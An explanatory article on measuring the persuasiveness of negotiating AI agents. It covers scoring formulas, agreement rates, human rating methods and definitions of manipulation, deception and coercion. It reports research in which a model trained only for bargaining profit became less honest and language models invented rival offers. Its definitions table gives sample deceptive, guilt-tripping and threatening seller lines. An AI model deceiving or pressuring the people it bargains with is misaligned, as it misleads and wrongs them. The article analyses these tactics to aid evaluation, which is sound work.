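# Measuring how persuasive a negotiating AI agent is, and when persuasion becomes manipulation

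## What a negotiating agent does and what counts as persuasion

A negotiating dialogue agent is a computer program that bargains in ordinary language with a person or another program, either for itself or for someone it represents. Researchers have built such agents to haggle over second-hand goods, divide up sets of objects and agree on the terms of a job. They usually judge how persuasive an agent is by asking the people who talked to it or by looking at the price it got, but neither method shows whether the agent won by honest argument.

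*Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) includes a negotiation over a used television, advertised at $275 and described as about ten years old with a new lamp. The buyer asks about scratches and repairs, and the seller says nothing is wrong with it. The buyer then says $275 is a little high for a television that old and offers $150. The seller comes down to $245 and adds free delivery if the buyer lives nearby. The buyer proposes $225 with delivery, and the seller agrees. Later researchers have built on the paper's collection of such dialogues.

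The $275 is the listing price, which the seller advertises and both sides can see. The buyer's private figure of $192 is a target price, the price a party hopes to reach. A party may accept a price worse than its target, as this buyer did by paying $33 more. The reservation price is the worst price a party would accept, meaning the most a buyer would pay or the least a seller would take. It usually depends on the party's alternatives. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a kilogram of rice that the buyer could get elsewhere for $2.00 and the seller could sell elsewhere for $1.00. Any price between the two leaves both parties better off than walking away. If the seller's reservation price were above the buyer's, no amount of talk should produce a deal.

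Nobody gave the two people haggling over the television a reservation price, so the true range for that deal is unknown. When He and colleagues built agents for the same task, they had to assume a range. They set every seller's floor at 0.7 times the listing price and the buyer's ceiling at the listing price. For the television, that gives a range of $192.50 to $275, with $225 a little below the middle.

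### The CraigslistBargain task

He and colleagues called their task CraigslistBargain, after the classified-advertising site Craigslist. They scraped 1,402 postings from its San Francisco Bay Area pages, covering housing, furniture, cars, bikes, phones and electronics. They turned each posting into three scenarios, with the buyer's target at 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 times the listing price (the television is a 0.7 case). Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, played buyer and seller. Both saw the description, any photographs and the listing price, but only the buyer saw the target. They took turns typing messages in their own words. Either could enter a formal offer at any time for the other to accept or reject, and either could quit without a deal. This produced 6,682 dialogues, averaging 9.2 turns.

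Earlier datasets of this kind came from games, such as one in which two people divide up hats, books and balls, and most of what the players typed was bare offers. Real goods give people more to talk about. The researchers also encouraged the workers to embellish the item and to trade side offers such as free delivery, and they did. One asked for a lower price, saying the item was for their very sick mother and that they had to take leave from work to care for her. The workers were playing parts, so the mother may well have been invented. The worker who vouched for the television had never seen it and knew only what the posting said. Honesty is therefore hard to study with these dialogues, because there is often no fact to check a claim against.

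To build agents for the task, He and colleagues separated choosing a move from wording it. A parser uses simple pattern-matching rules to reduce the other side's sentence to a short code, so the buyer's offer of $150 for the television becomes propose(150). The manager, a small neural network trained on the sequences of codes in human dialogues, picks the next code, for example counter(245). The generator then finds a sentence that a person used at a similar point and inserts the new price. The manager's only input is the codes, so it cannot learn that one argument for $245 is more persuasive than another.

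The researchers made the split because networks that chose every word themselves tended to become incoherent when trained for reward. One network trained to get the best price used the same three sentences for 81.6% of everything it typed. The split agents stayed coherent, but the one trained for price learned to name a figure and refuse to change it. Its practice partner, a model of human bargainers, often gave in after a few rounds, whereas real people got annoyed. The agent reached agreement in 22% of its negotiations, compared with 91% for pairs of humans, although the average price of the deals it did close was its own target.

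Another of their agents followed a fixed price rule. It always split the difference and turned down any offer worse than the assumed limit. On a scale where 1 is the agent's own target, it averaged 0.23, compared with −0.07 for the human workers and 0.06 for a similar agent without the rule. It also failed to reach a deal more often than the humans did. Splitting the difference is not an argument, so a better price is weak evidence of better persuasion in the everyday sense.

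Most agents of that period were small networks of this sort, which learned from human dialogues or by reinforcement learning (training by reward). By 2023, some researchers were instead giving instructions to general language models such as GPT-4, according to *Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Experiments have also grown larger. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five leading models.

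### What people mean by "persuasive"

Suppose an agent had sold the television for $225. A researcher could ask the buyer how persuasive the agent was, which gives its perceived persuasiveness, or look at the price it obtained. The researcher could also measure the agent's persuasive effect, which is the difference in what people believe or do between those who talked to the agent and a control group who did not. For example, buyers who talked to the agent might expect the set to last another five years, while similar buyers who only read the advertisement expect two.

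All of these are called persuasiveness, and researchers often use them interchangeably. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pools seven studies that measured different things, including attitude change, compliance, intentions, support for a policy and people's own ratings of how effective a message was. It uses the measure from each study that is closest to a real change in belief or behaviour. Ratings can overstate success because people may give the answer that looks good or may be judging a hypothetical situation. Zhan and colleagues sort the usual metrics for negotiation agents into goal-based, game-based and human evaluation, with no separate category for measured changes in belief.

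A small experiment outside bargaining shows why it matters to distinguish how persuasive people say an agent is from how far it changes their opinions. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people each hold four conversations in a virtual-reality headset with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In two of the four, one in each half of the session, the chatbot received data on their heart rate and pupil size. During the first half, people did not know this, and they rated the sensing version 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness and the ordinary version 2.33. Halfway through, the researchers told them about the sensors, and the gap in ratings shrank to 0.33 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. The sensing version also moved attitudes further towards its position than the ordinary version did, by an average of 0.57 points over the whole study, with no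 clear sign that the announcement affected this difference. With so few people, however, the study could have missed a real change. The announcement also always came at the same point, so the drop in ratings may partly reflect fatigue from the two earlier conversations.

People can also rate deals as equally fair when the prices differ. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude models buy and sell belongings for them, with no human stepping in. Some of the markets mixed a stronger model, Opus 4.5, with a weaker one, Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken folding bike went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku sold it to the same buyer. Yet the employees rated the fairness of the two models' deals at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale,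 where 4 meant even-handed. These ratings are related to perceived persuasiveness but don't measure it directly, because the employees were judging fairness and had not taken part in the conversations. When asked to rank whole bundles of purchases and sales, 17 of the 28 people who had tried both models in the mixed markets preferred their Opus results. Still, if people's ratings of a deal barely reflect a worse price, they are a poor substitute for the price.

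### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Ratings, prices and changes in belief don't show how the agent got its result. Two papers led by researchers at Google DeepMind supply most of the terms needed to describe its methods: *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). Both use "persuasion" broadly to include manipulation as well as honest argument, but not coercion. Deception is one form of manipulation.

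| Term | Working definition | What a television seller might type |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Influence through reasons and evidence that the other person can examine and reject | "I replaced the lamp in March. Here's the receipt, and you can watch it run before you pay." |
| Manipulation | Influence that bypasses or corrupts a person's reasoning, for example through false beliefs or exploited fear | "I've been so patient with you. Are you really going to do this to me over $20?" |
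| Deception | Deliberately causing a false belief | "Someone else just offered me $260," when nobody has |
| Coercion | Control of a person's actions through force or threats | "You gave me your address. Pay $275 or I'll smash your windows." |

The seller who complains about $20 may not have stated anything false. If the complaint works, it works by making the buyer feel guilty about an ordinary refusal. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) lists guilt trips among everyday manipulative tactics, though philosophers disagree about what, if anything, the tactics have in common. The list also includes exaggerating the advantages of a choice, so a dataset whose makers encouraged embellishment may contain manipulation by this standard. Nagging is on the list too. One agent that He and colleagues built, which was rewarded for long conversations, asked the seller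 of a $60 fitness tracker to take $36, asked twice more, and then entered $36 as its formal offer. Most people would probably call that stubborn rather than manipulative, but they might judge a tenth request differently.

It is hard to say what counts as deception in bargaining, because bargainers normally keep their limits to themselves. Miceli-Barone and colleagues score honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 is an outright lie, 1 is misleading but technically true, 2 is withholding information without lying, and 4 is full helpfulness even against one's own interest. A seller who would take $200 but doesn't say so scores a 2, whereas typing "I can't go below $245" would be a lie, even if such bluffs are customary. The definition of deception makes no exception for haggling, and it probably should not, since a member of the public facing an automated seller may not know to expect bluffing.

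Hard bargaining is easier to tell apart from coercion. Kiener's *Coercion* explains the usual test, which goes back to the philosopher Robert Nozick. A proposal is a threat if it would make someone worse off than some baseline unless they comply, and an offer if it would make them better off. The baseline can be what would normally happen or what morality requires. A seller who says of a television, "It's $245 or I sell it to someone else," is not making a threat on either baseline, because a buyer who refuses is left where they started and the seller has no duty to sell to them. Some philosophers think that an offer can also coerce if the other person has no acceptable alternative. That would rarely apply to televisions, but it could apply to housing, which is one of the CraigslistBargain categories.

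Real conversations mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line between the two is hard to maintain in practice, and mention a fitness coach who cites sound health research but also shames the client's body. Similarly, a television seller could show a genuine receipt and invent a rival buyer in the same message. El-Sayed and colleagues also hold that a seller who makes the case in technical terms the buyer cannot follow is no longer using rational persuasion, even if every term is correct.

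El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish process harm, which comes from the way someone is influenced, from outcome harm, which comes from what that person then believes or does. In their view, manipulation always involves process harm, because it fails to respect the person's ability to decide for themselves, but it doesn't always lead to outcome harm. If the imaginary rival hurries a buyer into paying $225 for a television that turns out to be worth $300, the buyer comes out ahead, but the rival has still wronged them. Rational persuasion involves no process harm but can still lead to outcome harm, as when a truthful seller convinces someone to spend their rent money.

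Suppose an agent sells the television for $260. It may have shown the receipt for the lamp and convinced the buyer that the set was worth the money, repeated "$260" until the buyer gave in, or invented the rival. The price is the same in each case, and the buyer's rating could easily be the same too. Adding a control group would not help to tell these cases apart. Akbulut and colleagues compare people who talked to a model with people who only read information cards, and they call the difference "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy because honest arguments may have produced some of it.

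An agent could plausibly invent a rival. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, only to maximize its bargaining profit, it got better deals and became less honest. So when an agent scores well, evaluators still have to find out whether it argued well, bargained hard or misled the person on the other side.

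## Scoring the deal by its price

Most evaluations of a negotiating agent start by recording whether the two sides agreed, at what price and after how many messages. These figures are easy to collect and don't rely on anyone's opinion. But they all depend on more than how well the agent argued, and researchers calculate them differently, so the same sale can get very different scores.

### Agreement rate

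The agreement rate is the fraction of negotiations that end in a deal. What counts as a deal varies. For debt collection, *Everyone is unique* (2026) requires the collector and the debtor to agree on the discount, the share paid at once, the time of payment and the number of instalments within a limited number of turns.

A higher agreement rate helps both sides only when the buyer's reservation price is at least as high as the seller's. Otherwise, any agreement means at least one side has gone past its limit. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) therefore separately counts purchases over the buyer's budget and sales below the seller's wholesale cost.

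Strong models now rarely miss a possible deal or agree to one when they should walk away. In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 language models each bargain over a price in 1,800 simulated negotiations, a third of which had no price acceptable to both sides. Twelve of the models closed at least 95% of the possible deals, and only one model ever agreed to a deal when none was possible, once in 600 attempts. Because the models score so similarly on these measures, an evaluator has to compare the prices they negotiate to tell them apart.

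### The sale price ratio

The usual score for CraigslistBargain uses the listing price and the buyer's target. Zhou, He and colleagues (2019), in *A Dynamic Strategy Coach for Effective Negotiation*, define it as:

sale price ratio = (sale price − buyer's target) / (listing price − buyer's target)

For the television listed at $275 with a target of $192, the denominator is $83. A sale at $240 scores 48/83, or 0.58, and a sale at $150 scores −42/83, or −0.51. The $225 that the two workers agreed on scores 0.40. A higher ratio favours the seller, and it exceeds 1 if the buyer pays more than the listing price.

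The formula gives no value for a failed negotiation, which has no sale price, so researchers have to assign one. *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (2023) reverses the ratio for buyer agents, so that it rises as the price falls, and scores a failure as 0. *Planning with Diffusion Models for Target-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2025) uses separate versions for buyers and sellers and scores failures as 0 in both. A buyer that fails to reach a deal therefore scores the same as one that pays the full listing price, and a seller that fails scores the same as one that sells at the buyer's target. A seller agent offered $150 for the television would score better by refusing, even if its owner would have been glad to take the money.

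*Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) trains sellers on a simpler score, the sale price divided by the listing price, again with 0 for a failure. Under this score, any sale scores higher than no sale, even a sale below what the item cost the seller. He and colleagues rewarded their sellers on a scale with 0 at the midpoint between the target and the listing price and 1 at the listing price, and gave −1 for a failure.

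In the table, P is the sale price, L the listing price (also the seller's target), T the buyer's target and M the midpoint between L and T.

| Score | Formula | Sale at $240 | Sale at $150 | No deal | A higher score favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | (P − T) / (L − T) | 0.58 | −0.51 | No value | Seller |
| *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* | (P − L) / (T − L) | 0.42 | 1.51 | 0 | Buyer |
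| *Iterative Policy Optimization* | P / L | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0 | Seller |
| He and colleagues, seller's reward | (P − M) / (L − M) | 0.16 | −2.01 | −1 | Seller |

An agent can look excellent or terrible depending on how failed negotiations are scored. He and colleagues' price-trained agent reached agreement in 22% of its negotiations. On their scale, it averages 1.00 if failures are excluded and −0.56 if each failure counts as −1.

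### How the buyer's target distorts the ratio

Suppose an item listed at $100 sells for $60. The same sale gives a ratio of 0.20 if the buyer's target was $50, −0.33 if it was $70, and −3.0 if it was $90. CraigslistBargain sets these targets as fixed fractions of the listing price, so the differences in the ratio don't reflect what the item was worth.

The ratio divides by the gap between listing price and target, so a dollar changes the score more when the gap is small. For an item listed at $100, each dollar on the price moves the ratio by 0.02 if the target is $50 and by 0.10 if it is $90. An average over many sales therefore gives the most weight to the items with the smallest gaps. Suppose an agent sells nine such items for $70 each to buyers with a target of $50, scoring 0.40 each time, and then sells a tenth item for $60 to a buyer with a target of $90. Its average ratio falls to 0.06,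 although it took in an average of $69 per item. The median stays at 0.40. Reporting the three target levels separately would also help.

Percentage changes in the ratio are also easy to misread. Zhou and colleagues tested a program that watched a negotiation and suggested tactics to a human seller. Their final data included 100 negotiations with this coach, 100 in which sellers read a page of tips beforehand, and 100 with no help. The average ratio was 0.35 with the coach and 0.22 without help, which they describe as a 59% increase in profit. Profit rises by that much only if the buyer's target equals the seller's cost. For the television, raising the ratio from 0.22 to 0.35 raises the price from about $210 to about $221, so the seller takes in 5% more. Coached sellers also reached a deal in 83% of negotiations, compared with 66% for sellers with no help, which may be the more useful result.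 Sellers who only read the tips did worse than those with no help on both measures, with an average ratio of 0.19 and deals in 51% of negotiations.

One remedy for extreme scores is to clip them. *FishBargain* (Kong, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that bargains for sellers on Xianyu, a large Chinese second-hand marketplace. Its scoring formula replaces the buyer's target with the seller's lowest acceptable price, and it counts any score below 0 as 0 and any score above 1 as 1. Clipping the $100 item's three scores would give 0.20, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.07 instead of −1.04. This prevents a single sale from dominating the average. But an agent that sells at $10 then scores the same as one that sells at exactly the floor, so a clipped average can hide very bad deals.

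Kong and colleagues' formula, (deal price − seller's lowest price) / (seller's price − seller's lowest price), rises with the deal price, so a higher score favours the seller. They also state that a higher score means the buyer gains more, which contradicts the formula. The formula is probably right and the description wrong, because the system is meant to sell at the highest possible price and the researchers treat higher scores as better. The description closely matches one in *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner*, where it fits because that formula has the buyer's target in the denominator.

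On that reading, the full system raised the score from 0.05 to 0.15 and the rate of completed sales from 55% to 69%. Most of this came from a component that tracks the buyer's offers, which on its own reached 0.15 and 68%. With only the persuasive techniques added, such as humour, urgency and comparisons with other products, the score was 0.10 and the sales rate was 60%.

### Share of the possible gains

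If the evaluator knows both reservation prices, there is a better score. The possible gain is the distance between them, and the seller's share is:

seller's share = (sale price − seller's reservation price) / (buyer's reservation price − seller's reservation price)

Shea and Yu (2024), in *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies*, use a business-school exercise in which the seller of a used car cannot go below $12,500 and the buyer cannot go above $13,500. A sale at $13,200 gives the seller 0.70 of the $1,000 gain and the buyer the remaining 0.30, while a sale at $13,000 splits it equally. A failed negotiation scores 0 for both sides, which fits because neither is better off than before. The drawback is that someone has to assign the reservation prices, which nobody did for the Craigslist dialogues.

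If failed negotiations score 0, the average share equals the agreement rate multiplied by the average share among completed deals. Zhang and colleagues report all three figures. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a deal in 99.3% of the feasible negotiations and took an average of 0.699 of the gain in those deals, for an overall average of 0.694. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro reached a deal in 99.9% but took only 0.522 overall. GPT-4o-mini took 0.189, about half the 0.387 taken by a fixed rule that moved 30% of the way to its own limit with each offer.

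None of these differences can be due to persuasion. The simulated counterpart decides whether to accept, and what to offer next, based on the prices so far, the round and its own hidden character. A language model then puts the decision into words. The 13 models' shares differed nearly fourfold even though their arguments had no effect on these decisions.

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) combines several measures into a score for buyers, called MERIT, and applies it in nine simulated markets called AgoraBench. The first measure is the buyer's share of the range between the seller's cost and the most the buyer would pay. The second, "negotiation power", is (opening price − deal price) / (opening price − seller's cost). The third is how closely the item bought resembles the one the buyer wanted. Suppose a camera costs the seller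 $400, the buyer would pay up to $500, the seller opens at $550 and they agree on $450. The buyer's share is 0.50 and its negotiation power is 0.67. If the seller had opened at $700 and the deal had still been $450, the buyer's negotiation power would have been 0.83, higher only because the seller had asked for more.

Oh and colleagues chose MERIT's weights to match the judgments of 180 people who compared pairs of negotiations. MERIT predicted those judgments better than profit alone, scoring 0.80 against 0.68 on a measure where guessing gives 0.50. This suggests that it reflects what people want from a buyer, including getting the right item. Negotiations that end without a deal appear to count as zero, since one buyer that reached a deal in 4.9% of its negotiations averaged 0.098 on a scale that runs to about 3.

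### Number of turns

The last common measure is the average number of turns. Researchers usually treat fewer as better because a quick deal saves effort, but a low count doesn't favour either side. *Everyone is unique* averages over every conversation, including failures, so the collector's figure improves when a debtor walks out on the third turn and worsens when one is still arguing at the turn limit. The count measures only speed, so it needs to be read alongside the agreement rate and the price.

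### What else moves the price

Zhou and colleagues designed their coach to help sellers choose their words. Its advice included softer phrasing and personal stories, but also rejecting low bids and naming new prices. Coached sellers made 1.93 price proposals per negotiation, compared with 1.32 for uncoached sellers. The coached sellers' better prices may have come from the phrasing, the firmer bargaining or both.

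The opening offer also affects the price. In AgoraBench's simplest market, Gemini 1.5 Pro paid an average of $444.60 for a camera when the seller opened at $550, $432.10 when the seller opened at $520, and $422.60 when it made the first offer itself. Two other Gemini models also paid less when the seller opened lower, but one of them, Gemini 1.5 Flash, paid the most when it made the first offer.

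A seller's patience can determine whether the two sides agree on a price at all. Oh and colleagues tested a buyer that raised its bid in a straight line from 50% to 100% of its budget. Patient sellers kept talking until the negotiation deadlocked, and impatient ones left before the bids became attractive. For single items, this buyer's average deal rate was 43% against a patient seller model and 36% against an impatient one, though the models playing the buyer also differed.

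In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), Shah, Agarwal and colleagues compared language models with people in a house sale taken from *Language of Bargaining* (2023). The asking price was $240,000, the buyer could pay up to $235,000, and the seller could accept as little as $225,000. The people had earned a $1 bonus for every $1,000 they did better than their limit, up to $10. Each of four small OpenAI models played both sides of 100 negotiations. In one version the parties wrote freely, and in another they exchanged only numbers.

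People's median price was $230,000, the exact midpoint, with or without words. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000 in both versions. GPT-4.1-nano's median was $228,500 with words and $228,000 without, and o4-mini's was $226,300 and $226,000. Conversation therefore moved the median by $500 at most, which suggests that most of the gap between the models and the people came from how they made offers. Words could still have had an effect, because both sides could use them and a persuasive seller could have cancelled out a persuasive buyer.

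Shah and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each party's offers to see when it made concessions. They used the curve to calculate a rigidity index, which is 1 minus the fraction of the negotiation taken up by the fastest concessions. Human buyers scored 0.64 because they held their offers steady for most of the conversation and then conceded in a burst. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.008 as a buyer because it conceded throughout. Against instructions, sellers run by three of the four models also often revealed early on their reservation price, the lowest they would accept, so a buyer could get that price without persuasion.

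The models also made up alternatives, such as another offer. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to label the tactics and found this one about 7% of the time for o4-mini, 5% for GPT-4.1-nano and 3% for people. Because o4-mini negotiated against itself, its prices can't show whether making up alternatives got it a better deal.

The prices didn't reliably follow bargaining strength either. Shah and colleagues wrote six further scenarios in which one or both parties were desperate or had good alternatives. With details of the house supplied, GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six, while GPT-4.1-nano's was never below $233,800. The buyer prompts printed in the paper set a target of $225,000, which may explain some of the clustering there. Even so, an evaluator who looked only at GPT-4.1-nano's prices would judge it a very skilled seller, though it got much the same result from a weak position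 as from a strong one.

### Emotion and the deals that never happen

In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) told buyer and seller agents to act angry, fearful, sad, surprised, happy or neutral. The experiments covered all 36 pairings on 350 products with five language models. Happy buyers reached a deal in 28.9% of negotiations, neutral buyers in 15.3% and angry buyers in 0.39%. These rates are low partly because the buyer's budget was set at 80% of the seller's wholesale cost in half the negotiations, so the right outcome was no deal.

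Fearful buyers got the largest discounts, averaging 17.4% off the retail price, compared with 10.1% for happy buyers. But these averages cover only completed deals, and fearful buyers reached a deal in just 3.5% of their negotiations. Multiplying the discount by the deal rate gives a rough saving per negotiation of 0.6% of the retail price for fearful buyers and 2.9% for happy ones, which reverses the ranking. Sellers cut their prices fastest for angry buyers, but these buyers had the shortest negotiations, at 6.1 turns, and rejected the deal in 87% of them.

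The assigned emotion changed what the agents did as well as how they sounded. The instruction for anger included bargaining strategies such as "respond firmly" and "resist aggressive discount requests". Luca and colleagues found similar deal rates when they gave only the name of the emotion, but a model told only to be angry can still reject more offers. The experiment shows that a short instruction can greatly change the results, but not how much of the change was due to the wording of the agents' messages.

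Comparing the prices of completed deals can mislead even when the difference is large. *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026) reports an average price of 0.513 in English and 0.263 in Korean, on a scale where lower is better for the buyer. But the language affected which negotiations ended in a deal, and only two scenarios produced deals under every condition. The two averages therefore describe different sets of negotiations, and the paper does not conclude that buyers should bargain in Korean.

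### How much depends on the other side

A good price may mean that the agent was persuasive or that its counterpart was easy to persuade. To separate the two, *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) used a tournament of 1,049 games among 15 language-model agents. In each game, one agent, the holder, had $100 and was told to keep as much as it could. The other, the requester, tried to raise money for a cause. Every agent played both roles against every other.

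The holder's identity explained 47% of the variation in how much money changed hands, and the requester's explained 2%. Some of that gap came from a few extreme agents, including three that gave away almost nothing. Without them and two agents the researchers had trained on persuasive dialogues, the figures were 22% and 4%.

Sadab and colleagues also varied the appeal. In half the games the requester spoke for one identifiable person, and in the other half for a group in a crisis. Requesters named a particular person in 80% of their turns in the first version and 44% in the second, but holders gave a similar share of their money in both (19.8% and 22.0%). A statistical test ruled out all but a small difference in either direction.

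A different appeal might have worked better. When the researchers trained a small model on successful requests, the share it obtained rose from 44% to 68%, but the same model got only 2% from a holder trained to refuse. The holders were told to keep the money and the requesters were not allowed to deceive, so the holder may matter less in an ordinary sale. Still, an agent's average price means little unless the evaluator also reports whom it bargained with.

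### Fixing the offers and varying the words

To measure the effect of the wording, an evaluator has to keep the offers the same while the wording changes. For the television, the evaluator could set the seller's prices in advance ($275, $255, $245, $235 and finally $225), along with a rule for which bids to accept. A language model then words each offer in one of several styles. One style states only the price. Another adds a reason the buyer can check, such as a receipt for the new lamp, and a third adds pressure to decide quickly. The evaluator assigns each buyer to a style at random, and every buyer has the same reservation price.

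All the buyers then face the same schedule of offers and are randomly assigned to a version, so any difference in results beyond chance comes from the wording. The analysis has to include the buyers who walk away. For example, if 60 of 100 buyers accept the bare offers and 70 of 100 accept the offers with reasons, at an average price of $240 in both groups, comparing sale prices would show no effect. But if the seller's reservation price is $192.50, the seller gains an average of $28.50 per buyer in the first group and $33.25 in the second, so the reasons were worth $4.75 per buyer.

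The evaluator also needs to keep the terms of the deal the same. Free delivery is a concession, so it belongs in the schedule of offers, and a message that hints at a lower price later would spoil the comparison. Results depended heavily on the holder in Sadab and colleagues' tournament, so the test should include many different counterparts, and each style should meet a similar mix of them.

Much of what this design needs already exists. The agents built by He and colleagues choose a price before they choose their wording. Zhang and colleagues come close to the full design with a simulated counterpart that fixes its price first, so the wording cannot change it. Its messages gave clues to its attitude in some versions and few clues in others. Clues should have helped, but all 13 models took a smaller share of the gains when the clues were present, by between 0.009 and 0.063, and the difference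 was statistically clear for nine of them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to friendly messages, which led the models to concede too much, and to pressure, which disrupted their bargaining.

A fixed schedule leaves out one part of persuasion, knowing when to give a reason instead of a discount. An evaluator could test for that by pairing each style of wording with both a firm schedule and a soft one. If reasons raise the seller's gain much more under the firm schedule, their main use is to get the buyer to accept a refusal to lower the price.

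## Asking people to rate how persuasive the agent was

The quickest way to learn whether an agent seemed persuasive is to ask someone. A researcher comparing two seller agents for the $275 television has to decide who will judge the agents, when, how to word the question, and how much money will be at stake. Any of these choices can affect which agent is rated more persuasive.

### Who judges, and when

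Either the person who bargained with the agent or someone who reads the transcript afterwards can rate how persuasive it was. The buyer knows whether the remark about the new lamp made the television seem worth more. An outside reader can only guess, but can read several transcripts in the time one negotiation takes and compare two agents selling the same item.

He et al. randomly assigned each worker to bargain with one of nine agents or another worker, then asked, "Do you think your partner demonstrated reasonable human behavior?" Answers ran from 1 (not at all) to 5 (definitely). Human partners averaged 4.3, the agent that split the difference 3.6, and the agent that learned to refuse any compromise 2.8. These scores measure human-likeness rather than persuasiveness, since a seller can behave like a human without persuading anyone.

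*Show, Price and Negotiate* (Parvaneh, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2019) used both readers and people who bargained with the agents as judges. Its agent, Price Negotiator, estimates what an item is worth from similar advertisements before it bargains. Twenty people compared it with an older agent. As readers, they mistook 49% of Price Negotiator's dialogues for human ones, against 35% of the older agent's. Shown two dialogues about the same item, they preferred Price Negotiator's pricing 69% of the time and its language 66% of the time. People who bargained with the agents rated Price Negotiator's pricing 4.3 and the older agent's 2.6. All three tests favoured Price Negotiator, but the bargaining test used 20 conversations in total, compared with 400 judgments for each of the other two.

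He et al. and Parvaneh et al. both questioned bargainers after the negotiation, when the buyer already knew the price, which can affect their answers. A buyer who paid $260 may conclude from having paid that the seller must have been persuasive. Asking earlier avoids this but interrupts the conversation and may put the buyer on guard. A reasonable compromise is to ask about the seller's arguments after the last message, just before the buyer accepts or rejects the deal, and to ask about satisfaction with the deal afterwards.

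### Wording and scale

The most direct approach is to ask people how far they agree with a statement about the agent's persuasiveness. DialoGraph, which presents a negotiation agent, used "My task partner was persuasive." But a buyer might agree with that statement because the seller changed the buyer's mind, argued well without changing it, or was pushy. Separate statements would help, such as "The seller gave me a reason to think the television was worth more" and "I felt under pressure to agree."

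People also use rating scales differently, so one person's 4 may be another's 3. Asking people to choose between two dialogues avoids this problem, but it shows only which dialogue they prefer, and both could be poor.

Oh and colleagues set the weights of their MERIT score using workers' choices between pairs of dialogues. Each worker read 20 pairs and said which dialogue was more favourable to the buyer, which was closer to a real decision, and which showed the better strategy. None of these questions is about persuasion. In the first ten pairs, both buyers got the same item. In the published example, one buyer pays $500 for a camera and the other pays $450, and each dialogue ends with a summary of the deal, so a worker could pick the better deal without reading any of the bargaining.

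To screen out careless workers, Oh and colleagues kept only those who gave the expected answer in at least seven of those first ten pairs. The expected answer was presumably the cheaper deal. If so, the check would also have removed attentive workers who cared more about how the buyer bargained than about the price. Someone choosing at random would pass about 17% of the time. The study paid $1.45 for a survey that the researchers expected to take ten minutes. It took 26 minutes on average, so workers earned $3.33 an hour and had a good reason to look for shortcuts.

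### Money at stake

A worker who plays the buyer doesn't pay for the television, so they may agree to $260 just to finish the task. They may also give a high rating to a charming seller whom they would have resisted if they were spending their own money.

Researchers can reduce this problem by tying pay to the result. In a simulated job negotiation in *Strategic Adaptation Under Contextual Change* (2026), 100 people each received $10 and could earn up to $5 more for their performance. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which people who completed at least five negotiations with AI agents could win prizes for their average results.

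A researcher could test how much the stakes matter by offering a random half of the buyers a bonus for negotiating a lower price. If the buyers without a bonus concede faster and rate the agent as more persuasive, some of its apparent persuasiveness comes from their having no money at stake.

### The Subjective Value Inventory

Negotiation researchers often use a longer questionnaire, the Subjective Value Inventory, which Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006) introduced in *What do people value when they negotiate?* They first asked 103 students, members of the public and professional negotiators what had mattered to them in their own negotiations. Negotiation theorists then sorted 40 examples from the answers, and four broad groups emerged: feelings about the deal, oneself, the process and the relationship. The researchers drafted 66 questions, tested them on students and kept the best four for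 each group.

People answer on a scale from 1 to 7 and can mark a question as not applicable. The table gives one question from each group, some shortened. The last column shows how closely the answers to each group tracked the points that 104 business students won in a practice negotiation. A value of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relation.

| Feelings about | Example question | Correlation with points won |
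|---|---|---|
| The deal | How satisfied are you with your own outcome? | 0.25 |
| Oneself | Did you "lose face" in the negotiation? | −0.06 |
| The process | Did your counterpart listen to your concerns? | 0.16 |
| The relationship | Did the negotiation make you trust your counterpart? | 0.05 |

Even the students' feelings about the deal were only weakly related to their results. Curhan and colleagues point out that negotiators rarely learn what the other side would have accepted, so they have to rely on intuition to judge how well they did.

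The answers did predict later choices. Weeks after the exercise, the students rated their past counterparts as possible teammates for another exercise that counted towards their grade. Those who had given higher scores on the inventory were keener to work with the same person again, whereas the points they had won made no clear difference. Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010) then studied two-round negotiations in *The objective value of subjective value*. People who felt better after the first round got better results in the second, even after accounting for their first-round results.

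The inventory may be more useful than a rating of persuasiveness for a company that wants its customers to come back. But none of the 16 questions is about whether the counterpart was persuasive. A very persuasive seller could leave one buyer delighted and another feeling talked into the deal. Vaccaro and colleagues found that agents whose instructions stressed warmth scored higher on the inventory, but warmth is only one way to persuade someone.

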